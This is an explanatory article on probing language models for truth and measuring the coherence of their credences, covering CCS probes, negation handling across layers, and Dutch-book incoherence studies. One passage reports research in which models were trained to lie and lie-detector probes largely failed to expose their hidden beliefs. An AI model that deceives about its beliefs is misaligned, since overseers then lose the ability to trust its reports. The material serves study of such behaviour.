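Burns and colleagues turn each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, x⁺, which answers "Yes", and x⁻, which answers "No". The texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the difference due to the last word, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

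If a model represents every "Yes" text as slightly truer than it should, this step also removes that bias, which matters for measuring inconsistency. The bias is part of the average that is subtracted before training begins.

The probe then assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each text, and training adjusts its weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

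The first term is zero when the two readings sum to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither reading is near 0. For p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.3, the first term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.13.

Training rarely makes the readings sum to exactly 1, so Burns and colleagues average the two estimates of "yes":

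score = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

In the example, the score is ½ (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. A score above 0.5 counts as one answer and a score below 0.5 as the other, but the loss does not determine which answer means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both labellings on each test set and kept the more accurate one, so a CCS probe's accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

Their results were encouraging at the time. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for favouring one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of the answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%, which suggested that the model's internal states held correct information missing from its answers. However,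 according to a footnote, starting with correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

Levinstein and Herrmann had less success with CCS. Their probes reached a very low loss on plain sentences and their negations, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At two of the three layers they tried, the nonlinear probes had learned which sentence in each pair was negated, despite the normalisation. A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negation has zero loss, but it would classify "The moon is made of cheese" as true.

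### What the averaged score leaves out

Six pairs of readings show what happens when a researcher keeps only the score.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Sum | Loss | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The last three rows have the same score. With 0.5 and 0.5, the probe finds no difference between the two answers, and with 0.9 and 0.9, it strongly marks both as true. Averaging makes both cases look like ignorance, so the results don't show that the second is a contradiction.

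Both readings can be recovered if the score is kept with a second number, the excess, equal to ½ [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]. Then p(x⁺) is the score plus the excess, and p(x⁻) is 1 minus the score, plus the excess. If the bridge readings of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A came from such a pair, the score would be 0.7 and the excess 0.1, the same credence and lean that the charitable interpreter proposed. Averaging assumes that a credence and a lean explain the readings for every statement, without testing whether the lean is the same throughout.

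The score also isn't a credence, even when the pair is coherent. Suppose the model's credence in A is 0.6. A probe that gave 0.6 for A and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16, while one that gave 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001. As Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out, training pushes the readings towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is, so CCS could at best recover full beliefs.

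In the table, the loss is 0.65 when both answers are marked false and 1.45 when both are marked true, although the two cases are equally contradictory. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call this an unmotivated downward bias and use a symmetrical version of the loss in their experiments.

### Coherent readings of something else

Farquhar and colleagues' main objection is more serious. They proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the consistency conditions, whereas Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features of a model's activations other than truth would. For example, suppose p(x⁺) is 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and p(x⁻) is 1 − p(x⁺). The readings always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

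A second theorem shows that a low loss is compatible with every possible set of answers. One can take any trained probe and any chosen set of answers, and replace both readings with 1 minus their value on each question where the answer should change. For instance, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.1 and 0.7. The averaged score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but the sum of the readings still differs from 1 by 0.2, and with the symmetrical loss the total does not change.

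The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe on real activations might be unable to express most of them, and training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They took film reviews, added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their starting weights. The probes classified the reviews well without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to chance, and a substantial number of them perfectly separated the prompts by which word had been added.

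In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another version, Alice correctly identified the topic of a text unless it was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer on texts about companies but still did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a researcher who trained only one could have reported either result as the model's belief.

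These probes may not have followed Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the film-review version, a probe could get the same result by checking whether the two opinion words in the prompt match. Such a probe would still be tracking something other than truth, but something much simpler than a simulated person's view.

They also found that CCS makes much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the data varies most, without using consistency. This suggests that the consistency term has little effect on CCS's predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that normalisation, which subtracts the averages, removes the most salient difference within the pairs, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge.

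Farquhar and colleagues expected simulated characters to remain a problem for methods after CCS, because a character's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. Later evidence supports this, including for probes trained with labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers both came from the same persona prompt. They propose using training data in which truth is not correlated with other features.

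*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, and checked the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities worked better on more capable models, but all three did much worse on the models trained to lie. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Lying is a harder test than negation, though, so a probe that fails it might still give usable readings when the prompt doesn't call for deceit.

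### Truth and polarity

Probes trained on affirmative sentences often got negations backwards. Poor generalisation alone doesn't explain this, because it should give accuracy near 50%. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that two directions in the model's internal states explain the reversal. The general truth direction separates true sentences from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-dependent direction reverses for negations, so true affirmative sentences lie on the same side as false negations. Both directions separate true from false among affirmative sentences, so training only on those doesn't favour either one, and the probe learns a mixture.

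Suppose that truth shifts the activations by a distance G along the general direction and P along the polarity direction, and that the two directions are at right angles. A true affirmative sentence sits at (G, P) and a false one at (−G, −P), while a true negation sits at (G, −P) and a false one at (−G, P). The probe's weights, learned from affirmative sentences, point towards (G, P). Taking the dot product with (G, P) gives a score of G² + P² for a true affirmative sentence and G² − P² for a true negation, with the signs reversed for false sentences. A positive score means a reading above 0.5.

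| Sentence | Polarity stronger (G = 1, P = 2) | General truth stronger (G = 2, P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A, when A is true | +5 | +5 |
| not-A, when A is true | +3 | −3 |
| A, when A is false | −5 | −5 |
| not-A, when A is false | −3 | +3 |

When polarity is stronger, the probe marks both A and not-A as true if A is true, and both as false if A is false, so every pair looks like a contradiction. The activations still separate true from false well along the general direction, and a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences could find that direction. The contradiction in the first column therefore comes from the probe's training data.

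### One layer is not enough

Bao and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the models instead. In increasingly capable models, they trained probes on affirmative sentences about six subjects and tested them on the negations of those sentences.

| Model | Subjects on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
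| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

On the stronger models, simple linear probes did about as well as neural networks. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is in the weaker models and that capable models represent truth the same way in a statement and its negation. However, their threshold was low, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

They also tested one layer per model, the one where true and false sentences were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the Instruct version of the same model and found that a probe's performance on negations depends heavily on which layer it is trained on.

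From layer 4 onwards, their probes did almost perfectly on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". On negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every true negation below the false ones. The probes recovered in the middle layers and worked on both kinds of sentence from there onwards.

The two directions account for this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio of squares in the first column of the calculation. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one, whose share was falling. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think that Bürger's two-dimensional picture described a transitional stage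 in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

The choice of layer may also explain some of Bao and colleagues' results. Where G and P are equal, the calculation gives negations a score of zero, so a probe trained on affirmative sentences should do about as well as chance on them. Success on four of six subjects is not surprising at such a layer. The weakest model, which failed on all six, might have succeeded at a later layer. The trend with capability could then partly reflect how early each model finishes processing "not".

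A contradiction at one layer may come from a computation that the model hasn't finished. Suppose a probe at layer 7 gives 0.8 for both A and not-A. A researcher can retrain the probe at that layer with negations in the training set. If the contradiction disappears, it came from the probe. If it remains, the researcher can follow the pair through the later layers. If it disappears there, the model had probably not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence at layer 7. A contradiction that survives both checks is more likely to reflect the model's beliefs.

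Recovery in the middle layers is not guaranteed for harder statements. Poulis and colleagues also used sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Probes trained on these sentences reached only 0.82, and probes trained on the two-city version, which a model can solve without counting, reached 0.57. Most of the drop appeared once the list had three cities. Sentence length may explain part of the drop, since it grew with difficulty. The models also had at most 9 billion parameters.

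In the bridge example, this obstacle probably doesn't affect the reading for "A and B". Simple conjunctions behaved like single facts in these tests, and probes trained on single statements transferred to conjunctions on all six subjects (Bao et al.). But a statement such as "exactly three of these five bridges opened before 1900" might yield an incoherent pair of readings only because no linear probe separates true from false well at any layer.

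### How a model builds "not"

Research on how models process negation gives a reason why the middle layers matter. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced how models arrive at the next word after prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". One possibility was suppression, in which the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. The other was construction, in which the model first forms a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours words such as "mammal".

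They found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and construction was the more important. Attention first copies the representation of "not" to the position of the word it negates. Attention modules in the middle layers then carry a combined representation to the last token. In more than 80% of the examples, these modules' outputs promoted words related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".

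This fits the results from truth probes, since a probe at the last token cannot read a negated sentence properly until the combined representation reaches that token. The fit is only suggestive, because completing a phrase is a different task from judging whether a sentence is true, and Zhou and colleagues did not train truth probes. Their results also give a reason not to use the final layers by default. Some late attention heads promote answers that ignore the "not", so a model can represent a negation correctly and still answer wrongly.

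### Polarity-aware CCS

Contrast-consistent search compares "Yes" with "No" after one question. It doesn't compare the question with its negation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add that comparison. They train an ordinary CCS probe and take four readings for each pair of opposed statements. Write a⁺ and a⁻ for the readings of the first statement followed by "Yes" and by "No", and n⁺ and n⁻ for those of its opposite. Two metrics summarise the four numbers:

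Contradiction Index = a⁺n⁺ + a⁻n⁻

Polar Consistency = ½ [(a⁺ − n⁻)² + (a⁻ − n⁺)²] × sign(a⁺ − n⁺) × sign(n⁻ − a⁻)

The second measure, Polar Consistency, is based on the idea that a model should reject a statement's opposite as strongly as it agrees with the statement, so a⁺ should match n⁻ and a⁻ should match n⁺. Despite the name, the best value is near zero. The value is negative when the "Yes" readings favour one statement and the "No" readings favour the other. In one of the paper's examples, readings of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 (in the order a⁺, a⁻, n⁺, n⁻) give a Polar Consistency of 0.001 and a Contradiction Index of 0.17. Readings of 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46 give −0.21 and 0.74.

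The Contradiction Index can detect contradictions that are lost in averaging. If both statements read 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", the index is 0.82, while four readings of 0.5 give 0.5. But the index also rises with ordinary uncertainty. Coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.42, and the bridge readings of 0.8 and 0.4 give only slightly more, 0.44, if we assume "No" readings of 0.2 and 0.6. Four readings of 0.5 score worse than either, even though they are perfectly coherent. Polar Consistency separates these cases better, giving exactly 0 for the coherent pair and 0.04 for the bridge. However, if a⁺ and n⁺ are exactly equal, its sign term is zero, which makes the whole product zero however large the contradiction. Researchers should therefore report both metrics, preferably with the four readings.

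Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The test statements were harmful and harmless claims about social groups, so the results concern something close to approval and may not apply to factual belief. A probe that tracked offensiveness could produce the same pattern. In the larger models, only about half of the layers separated harmful from harmless statements with an accuracy above 0.625, the threshold for including a layer in the main comparison.

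Their control is also useful for facts. They replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" and repeated the measurements. In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average, while two ways of writing the opposed statements differed by only 0.030 and 0.073. The metrics therefore depended on the negation and not just on an extra word. For the bridge, the control sentence would be "The bridge did ttt open before 1900".

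### Choices and warning signs

Researchers should put a statement and its negation into the same prompt template and take both readings at the same token. Poulis and colleagues compared bare sentences with sentences placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions under the two templates were almost at right angles, while different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. A reading from a bare sentence is therefore not directly comparable with one from a question. Earlier text in the prompt can also shift a probe's readings, so it should be identical for the statement and its negation.

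The training set should contain true and false sentences, both affirmative and negated, with all sentences on some topics held back for testing. It is best to train a probe at every layer and choose the layer by accuracy on the held-back affirmative and negated sentences. Choosing the layer where the probabilities of A and not-A come closest to summing to 1 would be a mistake, because it selects for the coherence that the researcher wants to measure. Normalising affirmative and negated sentences separately can make them look more coherent than they are, because it removes any overall tendency of the probe to score either kind as true or false.

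A researcher who sees one of the following patterns should look for a fault in the measurement before blaming the model.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| True negations read lower than false ones | The probe has learned polarity | Retrain with negations, then compare later layers |
| The averaged score is near 0.5 | Ignorance or contradiction | Look at both readings and their sum |
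| Every pair exceeds 1 by about the same amount | A general lean towards "true" | Estimate the lean on statements with known answers |
| Pairs sum to 1 but accuracy is near chance | The probe tracks some other coherent feature | Check whether it separates sentences by the word "not" |
| New starting weights change the verdicts | Several features satisfy the loss | Compare with a probe trained on labels |
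| "ttt" in place of "not" changes nothing | The readings do not depend on negation | Discard them as a test of coherence |

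## Measuring inconsistency across a set of related statements

Adding the readings for A and not-A tests only that pair. The four readings about the bridge contain a second inconsistency that this sum misses. Given 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, the reading for "A and B" should be at least 0.5, but it is 0.3. Readings for hundreds of related statements may contain many overlapping inconsistencies. The usual way to measure them together comes from a theorem about betting that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937.

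### Bets that lose whatever happens

A ticket on A pays 1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in A should regard 0.8 as a fair price for the ticket, whether buying or selling. Suppose we treat the model's readings, 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A, as its prices, and a bettor sells it one ticket on each. The model pays 1.2. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the model gets 1 back and loses 0.2 for certain. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if each bet is fair by the agent's own credences but together they lose money whatever happens.

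The second fault allows another Dutch book. The bettor sells the model a ticket on A for 0.8 and one on B for 0.7, and buys a ticket on "A and B" from it for 0.3. The model pays a net 1.2. If both statements are true, it collects 2 and pays out 1. If only one is true, it collects 1, and if neither is, it collects nothing. It therefore receives at most 1 after payouts, and loses at least 0.2.

De Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. The proof that coherent credences allow no Dutch book is short. If the credences come from a single set of weights on the possible worlds, then each ticket's price equals its average payout under those weights, so any collection of tickets traded at these prices has an average gain of 0. A Dutch book would lose in every world, making its average gain negative, so no Dutch book can exist at these prices.

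For the other half, we can treat the four readings as a point in four-dimensional space. Each possible world is also a point, with coordinates of 0 and 1. In the order A, not-A, B, "A and B", the world where both statements are true is (1, 0, 1, 1). The coherent readings are the weighted averages of the world points, and they fill a flat-sided shape with no dents. If the model's readings lie outside this shape, a flat surface separates them from it. The tilt of that surface determines how many tickets of each kind the bettor should trade. The bets lose in every world because every world lies on the opposite side of the surface from the readings.

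As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains, this equivalence is useful for testing language models. A researcher who checks only negations may miss an inconsistency in the conjunctions. A search for the best Dutch book checks every constraint that the laws of probability place on the statements, so if it finds none, no other test of the same readings can show them to be incoherent. Like other coherence tests, the search requires knowing only how the statements are logically related, not which of them are true.

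The bets are only a way to measure inconsistency, and the result doesn't depend on whether the model wants money. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out that the method measures the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

### Guaranteed loss and distance

Doubling every bet doubles the loss, so the size of the loss means little by itself. In papers from 2002 and 2003, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane dealt with this by dividing the guaranteed loss by the size of the stakes, which can be measured in more than one way. If we limit the total number of tickets to 1, the best book against the bridge readings is half a ticket on A and half a ticket on not-A, and the guaranteed loss is 0.1. If we instead allow up to one ticket on each statement, the guaranteed loss from the best book is 0.2.

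Inconsistency can also be measured by how far the readings would have to move to become coherent. The two approaches give the same numbers because each way of limiting the stakes corresponds to a way of measuring distance.

| Limit on the stakes | Best book against the model | Guaranteed loss | Distance with the same value | Nearest coherent readings for A, not-A, B, "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
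| Stakes total at most 1 | Sell ½ on A and ½ on not-A | 0.1 | Largest change to any reading | Several, such as 0.70, 0.30, 0.65, 0.35 |
| Each stake is at most 1 | Sell 1 on A and 1 on not-A | 0.2 | Sum of the changes | 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Squared stakes total at most 1 | Sell A, not-A and B in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and buy as much of "A and B" as of B | 0.155 | Square root of the summed squared changes | 0.68, 0.32, 0.66, 0.34 |

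Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof for the first row and credits the general result to Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger, who showed in 2015 that Dutch-book measures and distance measures coincide and that linear programming can compute them. For the first row, let w₁ to w₄ be the weights of the worlds where both statements are true, only A is, only B is, and neither is. The program finds the smallest t for which some weights, none negative and adding up to 1, satisfy

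|w₁ + w₂ − 0.8| ≤ t, |w₃ + w₄ − 0.4| ≤ t, |w₁ + w₃ − 0.7| ≤ t, |w₁ − 0.3| ≤ t.

Standard software solves such problems quickly and also returns the stakes of the best book.

The third row is the usual straight-line distance, and we can work it out by hand. Call the new credences in A and B a and b, so that not-A gets 1 − a. Splitting the difference between A and not-A would give a = 0.7, but then "A and B" would need at least 0.4, which is more than its reading of 0.3. The lower limit on the conjunction therefore matters, and the nearest coherent set gives "A and B" exactly a + b − 1. It remains to minimise

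(a − 0.8)² + (a − 0.6)² + (b − 0.7)² + (a + b − 1.3)².

Setting the two slopes to zero gives 3a + b = 2.7 and a + 2b = 2, so a = 0.68 and b = 0.66. The readings change by 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04. The squares of these changes add up to 0.024, whose square root is about 0.155.

The choice of measure affects what a researcher notices. The first row gives 0.1 whether or not the set includes the readings for B and "A and B", because it counts only the worst fault. The straight-line distance rises from 0.141 for A and not-A alone to 0.155 for all four. In the second row, it is enough to change the 0.8, the same reading whose removal made the other three coherent, but none of these results shows which reading is wrong.

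Measures of this kind also matter for the theory of rationality. The philosopher Julia Staffel has developed an account in which thinkers who cannot be perfectly coherent can still be more or less coherent. Her account suits language models because nearly all of them are incoherent, so that label alone does little to distinguish them.

### Why the nearest coherent credences are more accurate

The coherent probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for not-A get a better Brier score than 0.8 and 0.4, whether or not A is true. Likewise, if the probabilities for the whole set of statements are incoherent, some coherent assignment gets a better score whichever of the statements are true.

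| World | Score of the original readings | Score of the nearest coherent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are true | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| Only A is true | 0.780 | 0.756 |
| Only B is true | 1.180 | 1.156 |
| Neither is true | 1.580 | 1.476 |

The score is the squared straight-line distance from the readings to the point for the actual world. The original readings, the nearest coherent readings and that point form a triangle, and its angle at the nearest coherent readings is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, moving a little from there towards the actual world would bring us closer to the original readings while staying inside the coherent shape, so we would not have started from the nearest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, replacing the original readings with the nearest coherent ones therefore lowers the score by at least the squared distance between them, here 0.024. Dragonevskiy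 credits this argument to Predd and colleagues (2009) and extends it to sets of readings made only partly coherent.

The guarantee covers only the total. If A is true, moving its reading from 0.8 to 0.68 makes that reading less accurate, and improvements in other readings make up for it. The new readings also assign zero probability to both statements being false, although nothing in the original readings suggests that the model did. Whether to adopt the nearest coherent credences as the model's beliefs is therefore a separate question about how to repair readings.

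### Three questions that cannot all have different answers

Checking statements two at a time can miss a serious inconsistency. Let C be the statement that the bridge is made of iron. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of A, B and C, and 0.9 to each of the statements "A and B have different truth values", "A and C have different truth values" and "B and C have different truth values".

The readings for each pair are consistent by themselves. For A and B, we can put a weight of 0.45 on A alone, 0.45 on B alone, 0.05 on both and 0.05 on neither. These weights produce all the readings for A and B, and similar weights work for the other pairs.

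But three yes-or-no answers can't all differ from one another, because if A and B differ, C must match one of them. In each of the eight possible worlds, either two of the pairs differ or none do, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. The readings add up to 2.7. A bettor who sells the model one ticket on each difference receives 2.7 and pays out at most 2, so the bettor gains at least 0.7, or about 0.23 per unit of total stake. That is more than twice the figure for the original bridge readings, even though every pair passed. In the nearest coherent set, each pair differs with probability 2/3.

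This also rules out any latent variable defined from the model's joint distribution over the three statements. A researcher could explain the readings for A and B alone with a hidden coin whose result usually makes one statement true and the other false, and could use separate coins for A and C and for B and C. But no single latent can explain all three pairs. It would need a joint distribution over the statements and the latent, and summing that over the latent's values would give a joint distribution over the statements. No such distribution fits the readings, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about natural latents don't apply here either. If the researcher first replaces each 0.9 with 2/3, a joint distribution exists, but any latents found in it belong to the repaired readings and may have no counterpart in the model.

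Testing larger groups of statements takes more computation. Linear programming is fast relative to the number of possible worlds, but that number doubles with each logically independent statement. Dragonevskiy shows that if the bettor may combine at most a fixed number of tickets, k, a computer can search for the best book in a time that grows only moderately with the number of statements. The full check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set. In the three-question example, the bettor has no guaranteed gain with k = 2 but can guarantee a gain of 0.7 with k = 3. Researchers who report that a model is nearly coherent should therefore give the size of the groups they tested.

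### How incoherent current models are

In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found that language models' probability judgements systematically broke identities that hold for any probability distribution. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts were consistent under relations such as negation and conjunction, and found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length. Later studies test more relations at once on newer models.

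Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, the measure in the first row of the table. They gave each model 60 days of returns on an unnamed stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to be in a given range. Four ranges and all their combinations, excluding "none" and "any", give 14 events. They asked each question in a new session with no access to the others. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". The last number should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. Trading a third of a ticket on each of these three events earns a guaranteed 0.011.

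Andrews and Sarkar did this for 100 combinations of stock and date with 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Part of the range may be specific to the task, because they tested only forecasts of stock returns. They also did not show that the ranking of the models would stay the same with a different prompt.

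Sets of statements with more logical links showed more inconsistency. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks jointly, the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.0024 on average, more than the model's entire score on the simpler task. Adding statements can never lower this measure, so some of the increase might have come from having more statements. To control for this, they compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely they were logically connected, and the more closely connected sets still scored higher. A model's score on isolated negation pairs therefore probably understates its incoherence.

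Small changes to the prompt also affected incoherence. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% raised it, and mentioning that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" raised it much more. Some irrelevant details increased the guaranteed profit tenfold. This does not seem to be mainly random variation, since 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions of the standard questions.

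### Separate sessions and a single conversation

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one query, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to the level of rounding error. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same with questions about world events. They tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
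- Monotonicity: an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes.
- Normalisation: the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1.

In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% probability that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% probability that it would not. For almost every combination of model (Gemini, Gemma 4 31B or Qwen 2.5 32B) and consistency requirement, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation. Within a single conversation, where each model could see its earlier answers, the share of scenarios with a violation fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma.

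Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation because a bettor can make any positive profit as large as desired by raising the stakes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane use normalisation to avoid this. With it, the Taiwan answers, which add up to 1.23, are clearly worse than Gemini's 50% and 55% for a Democrat winning or not winning the 2028 presidential election. Some of the paired descriptions also differ in meaning. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so unequal probabilities for "block" and "strike down" are not necessarily a fault. The 50% rate is good evidence that inconsistencies are common, but little evidence of how large they are.

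Answers may improve within one conversation because seeing the related statements leads the model to work out one set of beliefs that fits them all, or because the model subtracts its earlier answer from 1. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the elementary rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. A researcher who wants to know whether the model already had coherent credences should use separate sessions, because asking everything together may create the coherence. Andrews adds that all the questions should give the model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree.

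### One model, several readings

How researchers obtain the numbers matters as much as which statements they ask about. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a "typed-decision" model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. The researchers listed their affiliation as Northeastern University in Shenyang, not TypeSafe, the company that developed Jev. For comparison, they tested Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, using both the probability of its first token and a probability that it wrote out.

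Each of the 160 items was a short text with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For each label, Li and colleagues asked the system whether the label applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. In a tenth question, they asked the system to choose among all three.

| Reading | Average distance of a statement and its negation from a sum of 1 | Both on the same side of 0.5 |
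|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | 57 of 480 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 200 of 480 pairs |

The two readings of Qwen differ from each other by more than the better one differs from Jev, so a score for "the model's incoherence" depends on both the model and the method used to read it. Confidence can also distort such comparisons, because if a system always answers near 0 or 1 and picks the correct end, its probabilities for each pair will sum to nearly 1. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between Jev and the first-token reading on pairs where both gave similar probabilities, and the gap remained. One possible weakness is that TypeSafe may have tuned Jev on the public test suite that supplied 19 of the 60 medical items.

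Using three labels also helps show which probabilities are too high. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, or 0.38 each, instead of the one-third each that coherence requires. Its probabilities for the negated statements averaged about 0.67, almost exactly the required two-thirds. A general lean towards "yes", like the one that might explain the bridge readings, would have raised both averages. Negation pairs alone couldn't have shown where the excess was, because when a pair adds up to more than 1, either probability could be too high.

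CoherenceBench, presented at a workshop of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, also compares several readings of one model. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking to state its confidence in an answer, took the relative probabilities of "True" and "False" when it checked the answer, and used a method called SliCK, which samples 16 answers to a question and measures the share that agree.

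| Test | Stated confidence | True/False probability | Agreement of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from a sum of 1 over the different answers | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 by construction |
| Deviation from the product rule on two-step questions | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The first two readings were nearly always close to 1, even for incompatible answers. Six different answers to one question, each with a confidence of 1, would exceed the correct total of 1 by 5. On two-step questions, the same tendency made stated confidence look consistent, since 1 equals 1 times 1. Dragonevskiy reports a similar problem after training models against Dutch books, finding that at 7 billion parameters, very low incoherence occurred together with nearly maximal confidence on most items. Researchers should therefore publish the spread of the readings next to any coherence score.

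A full question in CoherenceBench might ask where the architect of a certain bridge was born, while the easier version names the architect. Matta and colleagues argue that anyone who answers the full question correctly must also answer the easier one correctly, so confidence should never be higher on the full question than on the easier one. The best-known result from CoherenceBench is that agreement between samples was lower on the easier version for 31.0% of questions.

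However, a coherent model could fail this test. Suppose it is 90% sure that Smith designed the bridge and certain that Smith was born in Leeds, so its confidence in "Leeds" is 0.9. The easier version then names the real architect, Jones, whose birthplace the model doesn't know, and its confidence falls to 0.2. The model was wrong about the architect, but its credences were coherent. The product-rule test has the same weakness, because it considers only the correct first step. The 31% figure therefore includes ordinary error as well as incoherence. Counting only the questions where the model already favours the right architect would partly separate the two.

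All these readings come from answers. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) instead probed the internal states of 12 open-weight models in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their probe gives each statement scores for "true", "false" and "neither" that sum to 1, with "neither" meant for statements about invented things. They studied how well a belief P survives alongside any other statement x that the model does not reject, so they also probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" and checked whether the readings for P, x and the conditional sentence were consistent with one another.

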